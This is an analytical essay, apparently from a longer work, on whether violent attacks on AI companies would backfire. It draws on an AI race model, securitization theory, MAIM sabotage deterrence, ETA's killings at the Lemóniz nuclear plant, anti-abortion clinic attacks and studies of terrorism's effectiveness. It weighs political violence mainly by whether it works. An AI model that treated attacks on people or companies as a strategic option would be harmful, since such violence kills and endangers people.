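Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how a race can lead careful teams to take risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

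The danger depends on the number of teams, *n*, the importance of capability, μ, and the enmity between teams, *e*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so with an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

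Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In an example with two teams and μ set at 1, the gap between the best and worst possible team counts as much as dropping every precaution.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both start with full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. At an enmity of 1, this gain is worth about 0.01, because winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. The cut also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and both teams keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5. At that point winning is worth only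 half as much, so the gain from another cut no longer exceeds the loss, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

At an enmity of 0.5, a team would gain only 0.005 from its first cut to safety and lose the same amount, so neither team cuts and the risk is zero. The general formula in this case is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where its rival would reduce its own precautions to overtake it. That point is the lead divided by enmity. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, a lead of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake, the rival would have to choose a safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. Losing gives the rival a 60 percent chance of seeing the leader succeed, which it values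 at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it doesn't try to overtake. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, because they are the most likely to be behind. When there are two teams, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*).

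The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have, with μ still at 1.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

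These numbers come from the model's formulas and are not forecasts. They are still useful for comparing the effects of different changes.

### How a security response changes the race

A government that treats AI as a contest between nations will probably raise enmity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that security language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. An official who thinks that losing to China would end the nation has an enmity close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse to them.

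But the government might also merge teams, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model. With two American developers and one Chinese developer, an enmity of 0.5, and everyone's capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 53 percent. If the American government merged its two developers and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 42 percent. If enmity rose to 1 and nobody merged, it would rise to 75 percent. If both happened, it would be 67 percent, so the country would have been safer if the government had not intervened.

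The result changes if enmity rises less. With two teams, known capabilities and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is *e* − *e*²/3, so the merger makes the race safer as long as enmity (*e*) stays below about 0.69. A government could therefore take over its developers and still reduce the danger if it did not come to hate or fear its rival much more in the process.

Secrecy can raise or lower the risk. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, but secrecy rules can't produce that, because a laboratory can test its own models. They can only hide those models from rivals, which moves the race from the last column of the table to the middle one. With two teams, this raises the risk from 42 to 56 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and makes no difference at an enmity of 1. If μ is 2 instead, so that skill matters more, hiding capabilities at an enmity of 1 lowers the risk from 42 to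 33 percent. A security-minded government would also spy on its rivals, which would undo some of the concealment.

An attack could affect any of these quantities, but it isn't obvious why an American attacking an American company would make the United States more hostile to China. Enmity would rise if officials blamed Beijing for the attack, as some lawmakers blamed it for opposition to data centres. Otherwise, an attack could raise enmity only indirectly, by giving more influence to officials who already saw AI as a contest with China.

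### What the model leaves out

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that everyone in the model suffers equally from a disaster. A company that expected to survive an accident that killed other people would have less reason to be careful. Every team in the model is also equally hostile to every other, though an American laboratory may feel very differently about Google and the Chinese army. Finally, the model leaves out the drawbacks of mergers. A merged national project might be badly run, and it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

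The more serious omission is time. The teams choose their level of safety once, so they can't slow down after a near miss or watch whether a rival is keeping a promise. Later models include time, and in some of them secrecy looks more harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can see a new capability only some time after a company has developed it, because companies have better models internally than they release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and his co-authors had already said in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

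Secrecy may help rivals who will race anyway, if it stops each from reacting to the other's progress, but it hurts rivals who might agree to slow down. Many people who warn against violence believe such an agreement is the best hope of avoiding a catastrophe. If they are right, the harm from secrecy matters more than the benefit.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging teams to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous, which is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, where the size of the leader's margin is important.

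### Sears on threats to all humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied the great powers' record with macrosecuritization and asked why states so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which people with a reasonable claim to be heard warn of a threat to human survival and propose extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger.

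Of the ten attempts Sears studied, four at least partly succeeded. These were the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ban biological weapons, repair the ozone layer and respond to the threat of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The six failures were the attempts to put atomic energy under international control, ban all nuclear weapons, stop global warming, treat climate change as an emergency, halt the loss of biodiversity and restrain AI.

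He studied three of them in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that success depended on agreement among the great powers. They could agree when their leaders mainly saw a danger to humanity, but when leaders mainly saw a danger to their own nation, they feared their rivals more than the threat they shared. Which view won depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence each view's domestic advocates had, and what the leaders believed.

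Atomic energy is the closest parallel to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build one until the Americans gave up theirs. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the paper *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Harry Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb, and giving it up had become very hard. The article suggests that AI could follow the same path, with each step looking fairly safe and profitable at the time.

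Several researchers have questioned parts of Sears's work. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, Belfield (2023) doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thought Sears could have used limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Sears had only ten cases, so reclassifying one or two makes a real difference to the results.

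The rivalry itself may cause both the language and the failure, since great powers that already distrust each other will tend to describe new technology in terms of national survival. Sears allowed for this by making the balance of power one of his conditions, but it means that changing how officials talk might achieve less than his followers hope. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) suggests another obstacle. The study, which covered nuclear weapons and climate change, found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone, or treat them as a permanent condition.

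In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about the consequences of successful macrosecuritization. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest, and powerful states could pass off their own interests as everyone's. Planetary security measures could also involve surveillance of the whole planet. Their warning applies to AI, since any agreement to stop dangerous training runs would need inspectors with intrusive powers. However, a narrow treaty on large data centres would intrude much less than a general hunt for dangerous knowledge.

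None of the ten cases is mainly about private attacks on scientists or companies, so Sears's work can't show whether a firebombing pushes a government toward the national view. It does suggest that such a push would be harmful, because it would make an agreement between great powers less likely.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks national security officials should take charge of advanced AI. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress could become extremely fast. He thought private companies could not protect such systems from Chinese spies and should not control them. He concluded that the US government would have to run a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

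His argument about safety depends on the United States having a lead. If it were far ahead of China, it could give up some of that lead to make its systems safe, but if it were only a couple of months ahead, every delay would risk defeat. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him. In its model, when capabilities are known and enmity is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.1 takes a 90 percent risk of disaster, while one with a margin of 0.6 takes a 40 percent risk. Better protection against theft would preserve the United States' lead.

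The same year, a critic used Sears's theory to argue that the essay would help bring about the dangerous race it described. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States "must win" and mostly presented China as the threat to survival. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" against six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI destroying humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, though, because an essay that rarely mentions humanity could still propose a policy that protects it.

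The critic makes a stronger point about whether officials would ever use the lead for safety. In the model, the leader knows how far ahead it is and does use its lead this way, but real officials may do neither. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed. A project that exists to win a race may keep racing when it is already far ahead or has no competitor.

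Aschenbrenner also expected superintelligence to give its owner an advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset. If so, the critic argued, a rival that saw the United States getting close would have a reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause without properly examining it. If only a vast state project could build such a system, governments could avoid the danger for a while by not funding one. One reader replied that claims about what AI will do and how states will respond are empirical, so critics should show that they are wrong rather than object to the effect of making them. That is reasonable, but a forecast of a race can help cause one if it persuades governments to compete.

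*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind a race between states but concludes that states should not race. It argues that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of a great power war, of losing control of AI and of damage to liberal democracy. The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Inspections and reliable promises could therefore make cooperation work by reducing each side's doubt about the other.

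If they are right, national securitization causes harm by weakening trust. But their conclusion depends on both governments believing that AI could escape control. A government convinced that its own project was safe and its rival's was not would still want to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a version of this the "Saviour's Trap" and suggests that it could arise between rational rivals simply because they invest different amounts in safety research.

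*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws on expert interviews to describe seven features that would make a state-run AI project safer, without taking a view on whether governments should centralise AI. For example, the project could plan in advance how to use automated researchers on safety as well as on capabilities. Officials who set up a project in the weeks after an attack would have little time for such planning, and would probably start with guards and security clearances.

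### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can also get involved in AI without building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang treat AI as pivotal for national security but argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would see it as a bid for dominance. They want states to deter one another from reckless AI projects, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

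They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state racing to superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, by hacking a training run or, at worst, attacking a data centre. They think this is already the default, because such projects are large and easy to disrupt. If both sides understood this, neither would gain by racing, and fear for national survival would lead them to hold back. This is an answer to Sears, since great powers could show restraint without agreeing that humanity comes first.

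The other measures are easier to defend. Governments can track advanced chips, help companies protect their models from foreign thieves and look for people trying to make biological weapons, none of which a company can do well alone. Aschenbrenner's critic agreed that some such measures are useful but thought ordinary politics could deliver them, as it does other cybersecurity rules. That seems right for most of them, but ordinary politics seems less able to deal with a foreign intelligence agency determined to steal a model.

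Deterrence by sabotage depends on much more doubtful assumptions. A rival would have to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it without starting a war. Lawfare notes that a country falling behind in a race for decisive weapons may launch a preventive attack as its last hope, and that commentators strongly disagree about whether it could disable the leader's AI without a full-scale war. It argues that the United States and China would probably both do better to call off the race and cooperate. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete. A stable arrangement between the United States and China could therefore fail because of Russia.

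Private attacks would make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. If a fire destroyed a large data centre, officials would have to work out quickly whether an arsonist or a foreign government had started it, and a mistake could lead them to retaliate against a country that had done nothing. No attack so far has come close to this, but such violence could increase the risk of war regardless of officials' attitudes to AI's critics.

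On balance, the case for state involvement is strongest for specific protections against theft and terrorism, and weakest for a national project to win an AI race. An attack that led only to such protections would probably not make a catastrophe more likely, and might make one less likely.

### Would China refuse to cooperate?

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* also predicts that China's government would immediately stop dealing with any movement linked to violence.

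China's record abroad doesn't support such a general rule. In July 2021 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, received a Taliban delegation in Tianjin, weeks before the group took Kabul by force. In July 2024 Beijing hosted talks among Palestinian factions, including Hamas. The Chinese government treats political violence at home very harshly, but it talks to violent groups elsewhere when it sees an advantage. A small Western campaign group has much less to offer than the Taliban did, so Beijing might well drop one at the first sign of trouble, though it would give up very little by doing so.

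Any agreement to restrain AI would be between governments, not activist groups, so Beijing would have no obvious reason to refuse a treaty with Washington because an American had attacked an American company. China also has its own reasons to worry about AI's dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 large language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that both countries want to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI against their infrastructure, and that they could coordinate on safety guidelines to prevent it. Violence by private groups can therefore give governments a reason to cooperate, though Brookings discusses attacks that use AI, not attacks on the companies that develop it.

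The clearest public refusal to cooperate in 2026 came at the start of October, when Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If he saw China mainly as a competitor, he would probably have refused even without the attacks in April.

Signing a treaty would not be enough either. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that Chinese regulators have little independence. They might enforce an AI treaty at first, then gradually give in to laboratories and local officials who found the rules inconvenient. This problem would exist even if Western campaigners were peaceful.

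The prediction of weaker cooperation is more plausible for unofficial contacts. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss dangers that their governments might later negotiate about. Chinese participants are more vulnerable than their Western colleagues if officials come to see such meetings as politically risky. If a Western organisation involved in the meetings had ties to an attacker, Chinese universities might stop letting their staff attend. Cancelled trips and withdrawn invitations after an attack would be evidence of this, especially if meetings on other scientific subjects went ahead.

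## Campaigns in which violence halted or reduced the activity it attacked

Someone who favours attacking AI companies could accept that governments might respond badly and still argue that violence sometimes works. Two campaigns, both of which killed people, give this argument some support. Armed separatists helped to stop a Spanish nuclear plant that was almost ready to open, and attacks on American abortion clinics reduced the number of abortions nearby.

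### The Lemóniz nuclear plant

In 1972, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, the Spanish electricity company Iberduero applied to build a nuclear plant at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast about 12 kilometres from Bilbao. It planned three more plants in the Basque Country and neighbouring Navarre. Opposition grew quickly after Franco died in 1975, and a march through Bilbao in July 1977 drew between 150,000 and 200,000 people (Serra Riera, 2026, *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)*). Protesters feared an accident so close to a city, complained that the company had not met the conditions of its permits, and believed the dictatorship had forced the plant on the Basques.

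ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, first attacked the Lemoniz nuclear plant in June 1977, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Its campaign killed five people who worked there. A bomb in March 1978 killed Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro and injured two others, according to Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. Another bomb killed Ángel Baños in June 1979. Early in 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the plant be demolished by an impossible deadline, and murdered him. In May 1982 it murdered his successor, Ángel Pascual. An ETA member also died after a gunfight with the plant's guards, and a civil guard shot and killed Gladys del Estal, a demonstrator, at a protest in Tudela.

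After Pascual's murder, the Spanish government and the Basque regional government both promised to finish the plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*. But they could not make people work there, and the plant never opened. Employees had stayed away for more than a year after Ryan's murder, and Iberduero said it had lost over $400 million in 1981, on top of the $2 billion it had already spent.

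In March 1982 the two governments and Iberduero agreed that the Basque government would manage the Lemóniz plant while the company kept ownership, which is the kind of response that people who warn against violence expect. ETA killed Pascual on the day the new public management company was created. Neither Huntingdon nor Tesla came under state management, so Lemóniz is better evidence that attacks can lead to absorption by the state. However, Iberduero was looking for a way out and had not ruled out nationalisation.

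The authorities also cracked down on protest. According to Serra Riera, police fired live rounds at a march on the plant in August 1981, injuring eight people, and officials banned a demonstration in Bilbao after Pascual's murder because of the tension the killing had caused. Lemóniz therefore supports some of the middle steps of the five-step argument, even though the attackers got what they wanted.

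The Socialist Party won the national election of October 1982 after promising to halt nuclear expansion. In 1984 its government cancelled five of the seven reactors under construction, including both at Lemóniz, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*. The other three cancelled reactors were at Valdecaballeros and Trillo, outside the Basque Country, so ETA's attacks on Lemóniz do not explain the national decision well.

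The electricity companies' finances explain it better. *¿España nuclearizada?*, by De la Torre and Rubio-Varas, traces their trouble to planners who had assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing as it had in the boom years. The planners wanted about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985. The companies borrowed heavily, much of it in foreign currency, and then the economy slowed, the peseta fell and interest rates rose. Iberduero's president told shareholders that by 1984 the industry owed its lenders 75 of every 100 pesetas it billed.

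The government limited nuclear capacity to 7,500 megawatts, took over the high-voltage grid and arranged compensation for the owners of the cancelled plants. La Marea's *España aún debe más de 184 millones de euros por la moratoria* (2015) puts the agreed compensation at about €4.4 billion, of which more than €184 million was still unpaid at the end of 2014. De la Torre and Rubio-Varas conclude that the moratorium was mainly a rescue of companies close to bankruptcy, and that ETA's violence distorted the political debate about it.

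This explanation works less well for Lemóniz itself. In late 1980 its opponents thought the plant was about to start up. If the engineers had kept working, at least one reactor might well have been producing electricity before the Socialists took office, and the moratorium did not close any running reactor. The stoppage also added to Iberduero's losses, so violence caused some of the financial trouble. ETA's killings probably decided what happened to Lemóniz, though not to Spain's nuclear programme. Even this is uncertain, because the plant had no evacuation plan until 1981, and new safety rules prompted by the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States delayed construction across Spain.

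Peaceful opposition had already stopped another of Iberduero's plants. At Deba, further along the coast, residents gave talks and collected signatures, the town council published a critical report, and the sculptor Eduardo Chillida designed a protest sticker with a print run of 200,000. The provincial government came out against the plant in 1976, and Iberduero withdrew its proposal. Deba was much easier to stop than Lemóniz because construction had not begun. Later mass protests also gave the Socialists reason to think that a moratorium would win votes.

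ETA's violence stigmatized the peaceful movement, as advocates warn, but did not destroy the reputation of the local antinuclear committees. Ryan's murder led to a general strike against ETA, and some activists left the movement. In 1983 the committees blamed their decline partly on the armed struggle, which had taken away their independence, and partly on the lack of a common goal now that work at Lemóniz had stopped. But they had broad support of their own, and Serra Riera reports that in 1981 the public trusted them more than anyone else involved in the dispute.

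### Attacks on abortion clinics

The effect of the American campaign against abortion is easier to measure because the attacks happened in many places at different times. Opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders against providers between 1973 and 2003. Since 1993 attackers have killed 11 people, including doctors, clinic staff and police officers.

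In 1993 a gunman murdered David Gunn, a doctor in Florida, and another attacker shot and wounded George Tiller, a doctor in Kansas. Congress responded with the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which Bill Clinton signed in 1994. The Act made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop someone from providing or obtaining reproductive health care. It covers people who sit in a clinic doorway as well as people who shoot doctors, though the penalties for a first nonviolent blockade are much lower. Blockades had closed clinics for weeks at a time, which gave Congress good reason to stop them even without the shootings, so the Act may not be a case of a crackdown spreading from violent offenders to peaceful ones.

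Federal protection has varied with the party in power. In 2025 Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted of invading or blockading clinics, and the Justice Department said it would use the Act to protect abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. The federation, which represents providers, counted 81 death threats and threats of harm that year, up from 38 in 2024. It blames weaker enforcement, political rhetoric and the ease of finding personal information online for emboldening extremists. A government's willingness to protect an industry evidently depends on whether it likes the industry, as the strong response to attacks on Tesla also suggested.

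Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, studied whether attacks reduced abortions. They used data from 1974 to 2000 on every American county that had an abortion provider at some point. They compared each of the 140 attacked counties before and after its first attack, and used the other counties to estimate what would have happened without one. Simply comparing attacked counties with the rest would have been misleading, because attackers chose places with more clinics and far more abortions.

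After an attack on an abortion provider, the abortion rate in the county fell by 8 to 9 percent, and the number of non-hospital providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 10 to 13 percent. Both stayed lower for years. The number of providers performing 400 to 999 abortions a year fell most, by about a third. The number of the largest providers hardly fell, perhaps because they could afford repairs and guards.

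The study suggests that fear mattered as well as damage. Attacks that caused more expensive damage did not reduce abortions more than other attacks, and abortion rates also fell in counties with many other clinics. Murders and attempted murders seem to have had a much larger effect than arson, but they were the first attack in only three counties, too few for a reliable estimate.

Jacobson and Royer conclude that the attacks mainly changed where women had abortions. Abortions rose in counties within 50 miles of an attack by enough to offset about two-thirds of the fall in the attacked counties, and the data are consistent with a complete offset. Births in the attacked counties rose by only about 1 percent between 7 and 11 months after an attack, then returned to their earlier trend. There were roughly 5,700 extra births across the 140 counties, compared with between 46,000 and 70,000 fewer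 abortions there in the first year.

These estimates are reliable only if attacks did not coincide with other local changes that reduced abortions. The economists checked for this in several ways. For example, they found that local news coverage of abortion did not rise before attacks, and that the effect was only slightly smaller when they allowed each county its own long-term trend. More seriously, the method can't detect fear that spread across the whole country. If Gunn's murder made doctors everywhere less willing to perform abortions, the comparison counties would have changed too. The number of providers per woman fell by more than 40 percent nationally from its peak, but the study can't show how much of that was due to violence.

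Anti-abortion violence reduced abortions in particular counties but did not change the law. The anti-abortion movement later won its greatest victory through ordinary politics. In 2022 a Supreme Court with three justices appointed by Trump ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many states then banned the procedure. American clinicians still provided more abortions in 2023 than in 2020, because many women travelled to other states or received pills by post.

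### How often terrorism achieves its aims

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) covers a much broader set of campaigns, those of all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Abrahms compared the groups' 42 stated policy aims with the outcomes. He rated each outcome as a total, partial or limited success or as no success, and treated only total and partial successes as policy successes.

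Three of the 42 aims counted as successes, a rate of 7 percent. Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia, drove out international peacekeepers in 1984 and the Israeli army in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers gained control of part of Sri Lanka, though the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. Counting limited successes would raise the rate to 17 percent. Abrahms's other choices favored the groups. He credited terrorism with every success, even where something else might have contributed, and subtracted nothing for backlash.

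All three successes belonged to groups that attacked military and diplomatic targets more often than civilian ones. Groups that mainly attacked civilians or businesses achieved none of their aims. Abrahms thinks people infer what attackers want from the damage the attacks do. If civilians die, a government concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in offering a compromise. On this view, firebombing an executive's house to get an AI treaty would make officials less likely to believe that a treaty would satisfy the attacker.

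Abrahms recorded ETA as a failure because it never obtained a Basque state, and he did not score stopping the Lemóniz power plant as one of its aims. His 7 percent success rate is therefore a poor guide to campaigns against a single project, whose aims are much smaller than winning a new country. Stopping AI everywhere is a far larger aim than stopping one plant, so the low rate may be more relevant to campaigns for a worldwide halt than to campaigns to close a local data centre.

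The political scientist Robert Pape, by contrast, had found that about half of the suicide terrorism campaigns he studied, which took place between 1980 and 2003, led to significant policy changes. Abrahms objected that nearly all of these campaigns targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape counted small concessions, such as the release of one prisoner, as victories. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as success.

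Later research found that terrorism had effects short of achieving the attackers' final aims. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that Israelis living near Palestinian attacks became more willing to give up territory, although very high levels of violence had the opposite effect. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas found that governments in African civil wars were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions.

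In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), Abrahms replied to his critics with a larger sample of 125 violent campaigns. Campaigns against civilian targets won concessions significantly less often than those against military targets. Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) also found that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win their wars, though their wars tended to last longer. These findings can be consistent, because a rebel group can use bombings to force negotiations and still not get what it was fighting for.

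None of these studies examines a close parallel to attacks on AI companies. Most of the groups studied were armed organisations that had territory, money or foreign backers and fought governments. A few people acting alone against private companies would have much less to bargain with. They also couldn't credibly offer to stop the violence in return for a concession, because nobody could make that promise on behalf of future attackers.

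### Which campaigns people remember

Abrahms used an official list partly to avoid choosing famous terrorist victories, which would have made terrorism look more effective than it is. But his list has the opposite bias, because it contains only groups that were still active after 2001 and so leaves out those that had already won and stopped fighting. Algeria's National Liberation Front, for example, bombed civilians during the war that ended French rule in 1962, then became the governing party.

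The historical record also exaggerates how often sabotage leads to a crackdown, because campaigns that provoke one are more likely to be written about. Writers remember the Huntingdon campaign largely because Parliament passed a law and judges imposed long sentences. Suppose 10 of 100 small sabotage campaigns provoke a crackdown and officials handle the other 90 as ordinary crime. If historians write about all 10 but only 10 of the 90, half of the recorded campaigns will have led to a crackdown, compared with 10 percent of all campaigns.

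Some effects of violence are also easy to overlook. A doctor who stops offering abortions after a colleague's clinic burns down doesn't appear in any law or court case. Historical examples may therefore overstate how often governments overreact and understate how often violence disrupts its target. Choosing Lemóniz because the plant never opened also creates a bias, since many projects went ahead despite sabotage.

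The best remedy is to choose cases without looking at how they turned out. Jacobson and Royer did this by including every county with a provider, whether or not anyone attacked it and whether or not abortions fell afterwards. Their study deserves more weight than the Lemóniz case because of this. A similar study of AI would need the comprehensive database of attacks that Lubrano says is missing, and the database would have to include attacks that led to nothing.

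### What is different about frontier AI

Nuclear power was closer to AI than abortion clinics were in its strategic value, since no government needed clinics to defend itself against a foreign rival. Franco's government set up a secret body for nuclear research in 1948, according to de la Torre and Rubio-Varas, and officials later hoped that reactors would free Spain from dependence on imported oil. Spain supported the Lemóniz nuclear plant through years of attacks and gave it up only when the state had more nuclear projects than it could pay for.

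AI is much harder for a government to give up than Lemóniz was, because many officials in Washington already believe that American security depends on staying ahead of China. Spain could generate electricity in other ways, and no enemy gained a military advantage when Lemóniz stayed shut. A government that lost an important AI laboratory to arson would have a strong reason to pay for a new one, guard it and find staff willing to work there. It could also move the work to a military base, which Iberduero could not do with its plant.

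AI's greater strategic importance makes violence less likely to stop its development. It does not show that violence would backfire by making AI more dangerous, because a government that values AI this highly may protect and speed up the work without any attack. It mostly weakens Lemóniz and the clinics as counterexamples to that claim.

The dangers the attackers feared also differ. An accident at the Lemóniz plant would have harmed people around Bilbao, so keeping it shut removed the local danger even if Spain built reactors elsewhere. Someone who believes every abortion is a killing would count each one prevented as a success. But a person who fears human extinction gains nothing from closing one AI laboratory if, as Yudkowsky argues, its rivals carry on. The clinic attacks suggest that AI work would also move elsewhere, since even frightened patients with limited money found other clinics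 nearby. AI developers can rent computing power in other countries, and customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

Stopping an activity can also put people in more danger. Spain burned more coal in the 1980s, and coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mainly through air pollution. If coal replaced much of the electricity that Lemóniz would have produced, abandoning the plant may have caused more deaths than it prevented, even without counting the people ETA killed.

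Something similar could happen with AI. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, with enmity at 0.5, an attack that cut the leader's margin from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent, because the leader would have to drop some precautions to stay ahead. The attack would still have disrupted its target as intended. It might even have persuaded a legislature to pass a moratorium, but that would not bind a rival in another country.

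A delay could still be valuable if people used the time to agree on a treaty or make AI systems safer. But rival companies would have to slow down too, and an arson attack on one company does not give the others a reason to wait.
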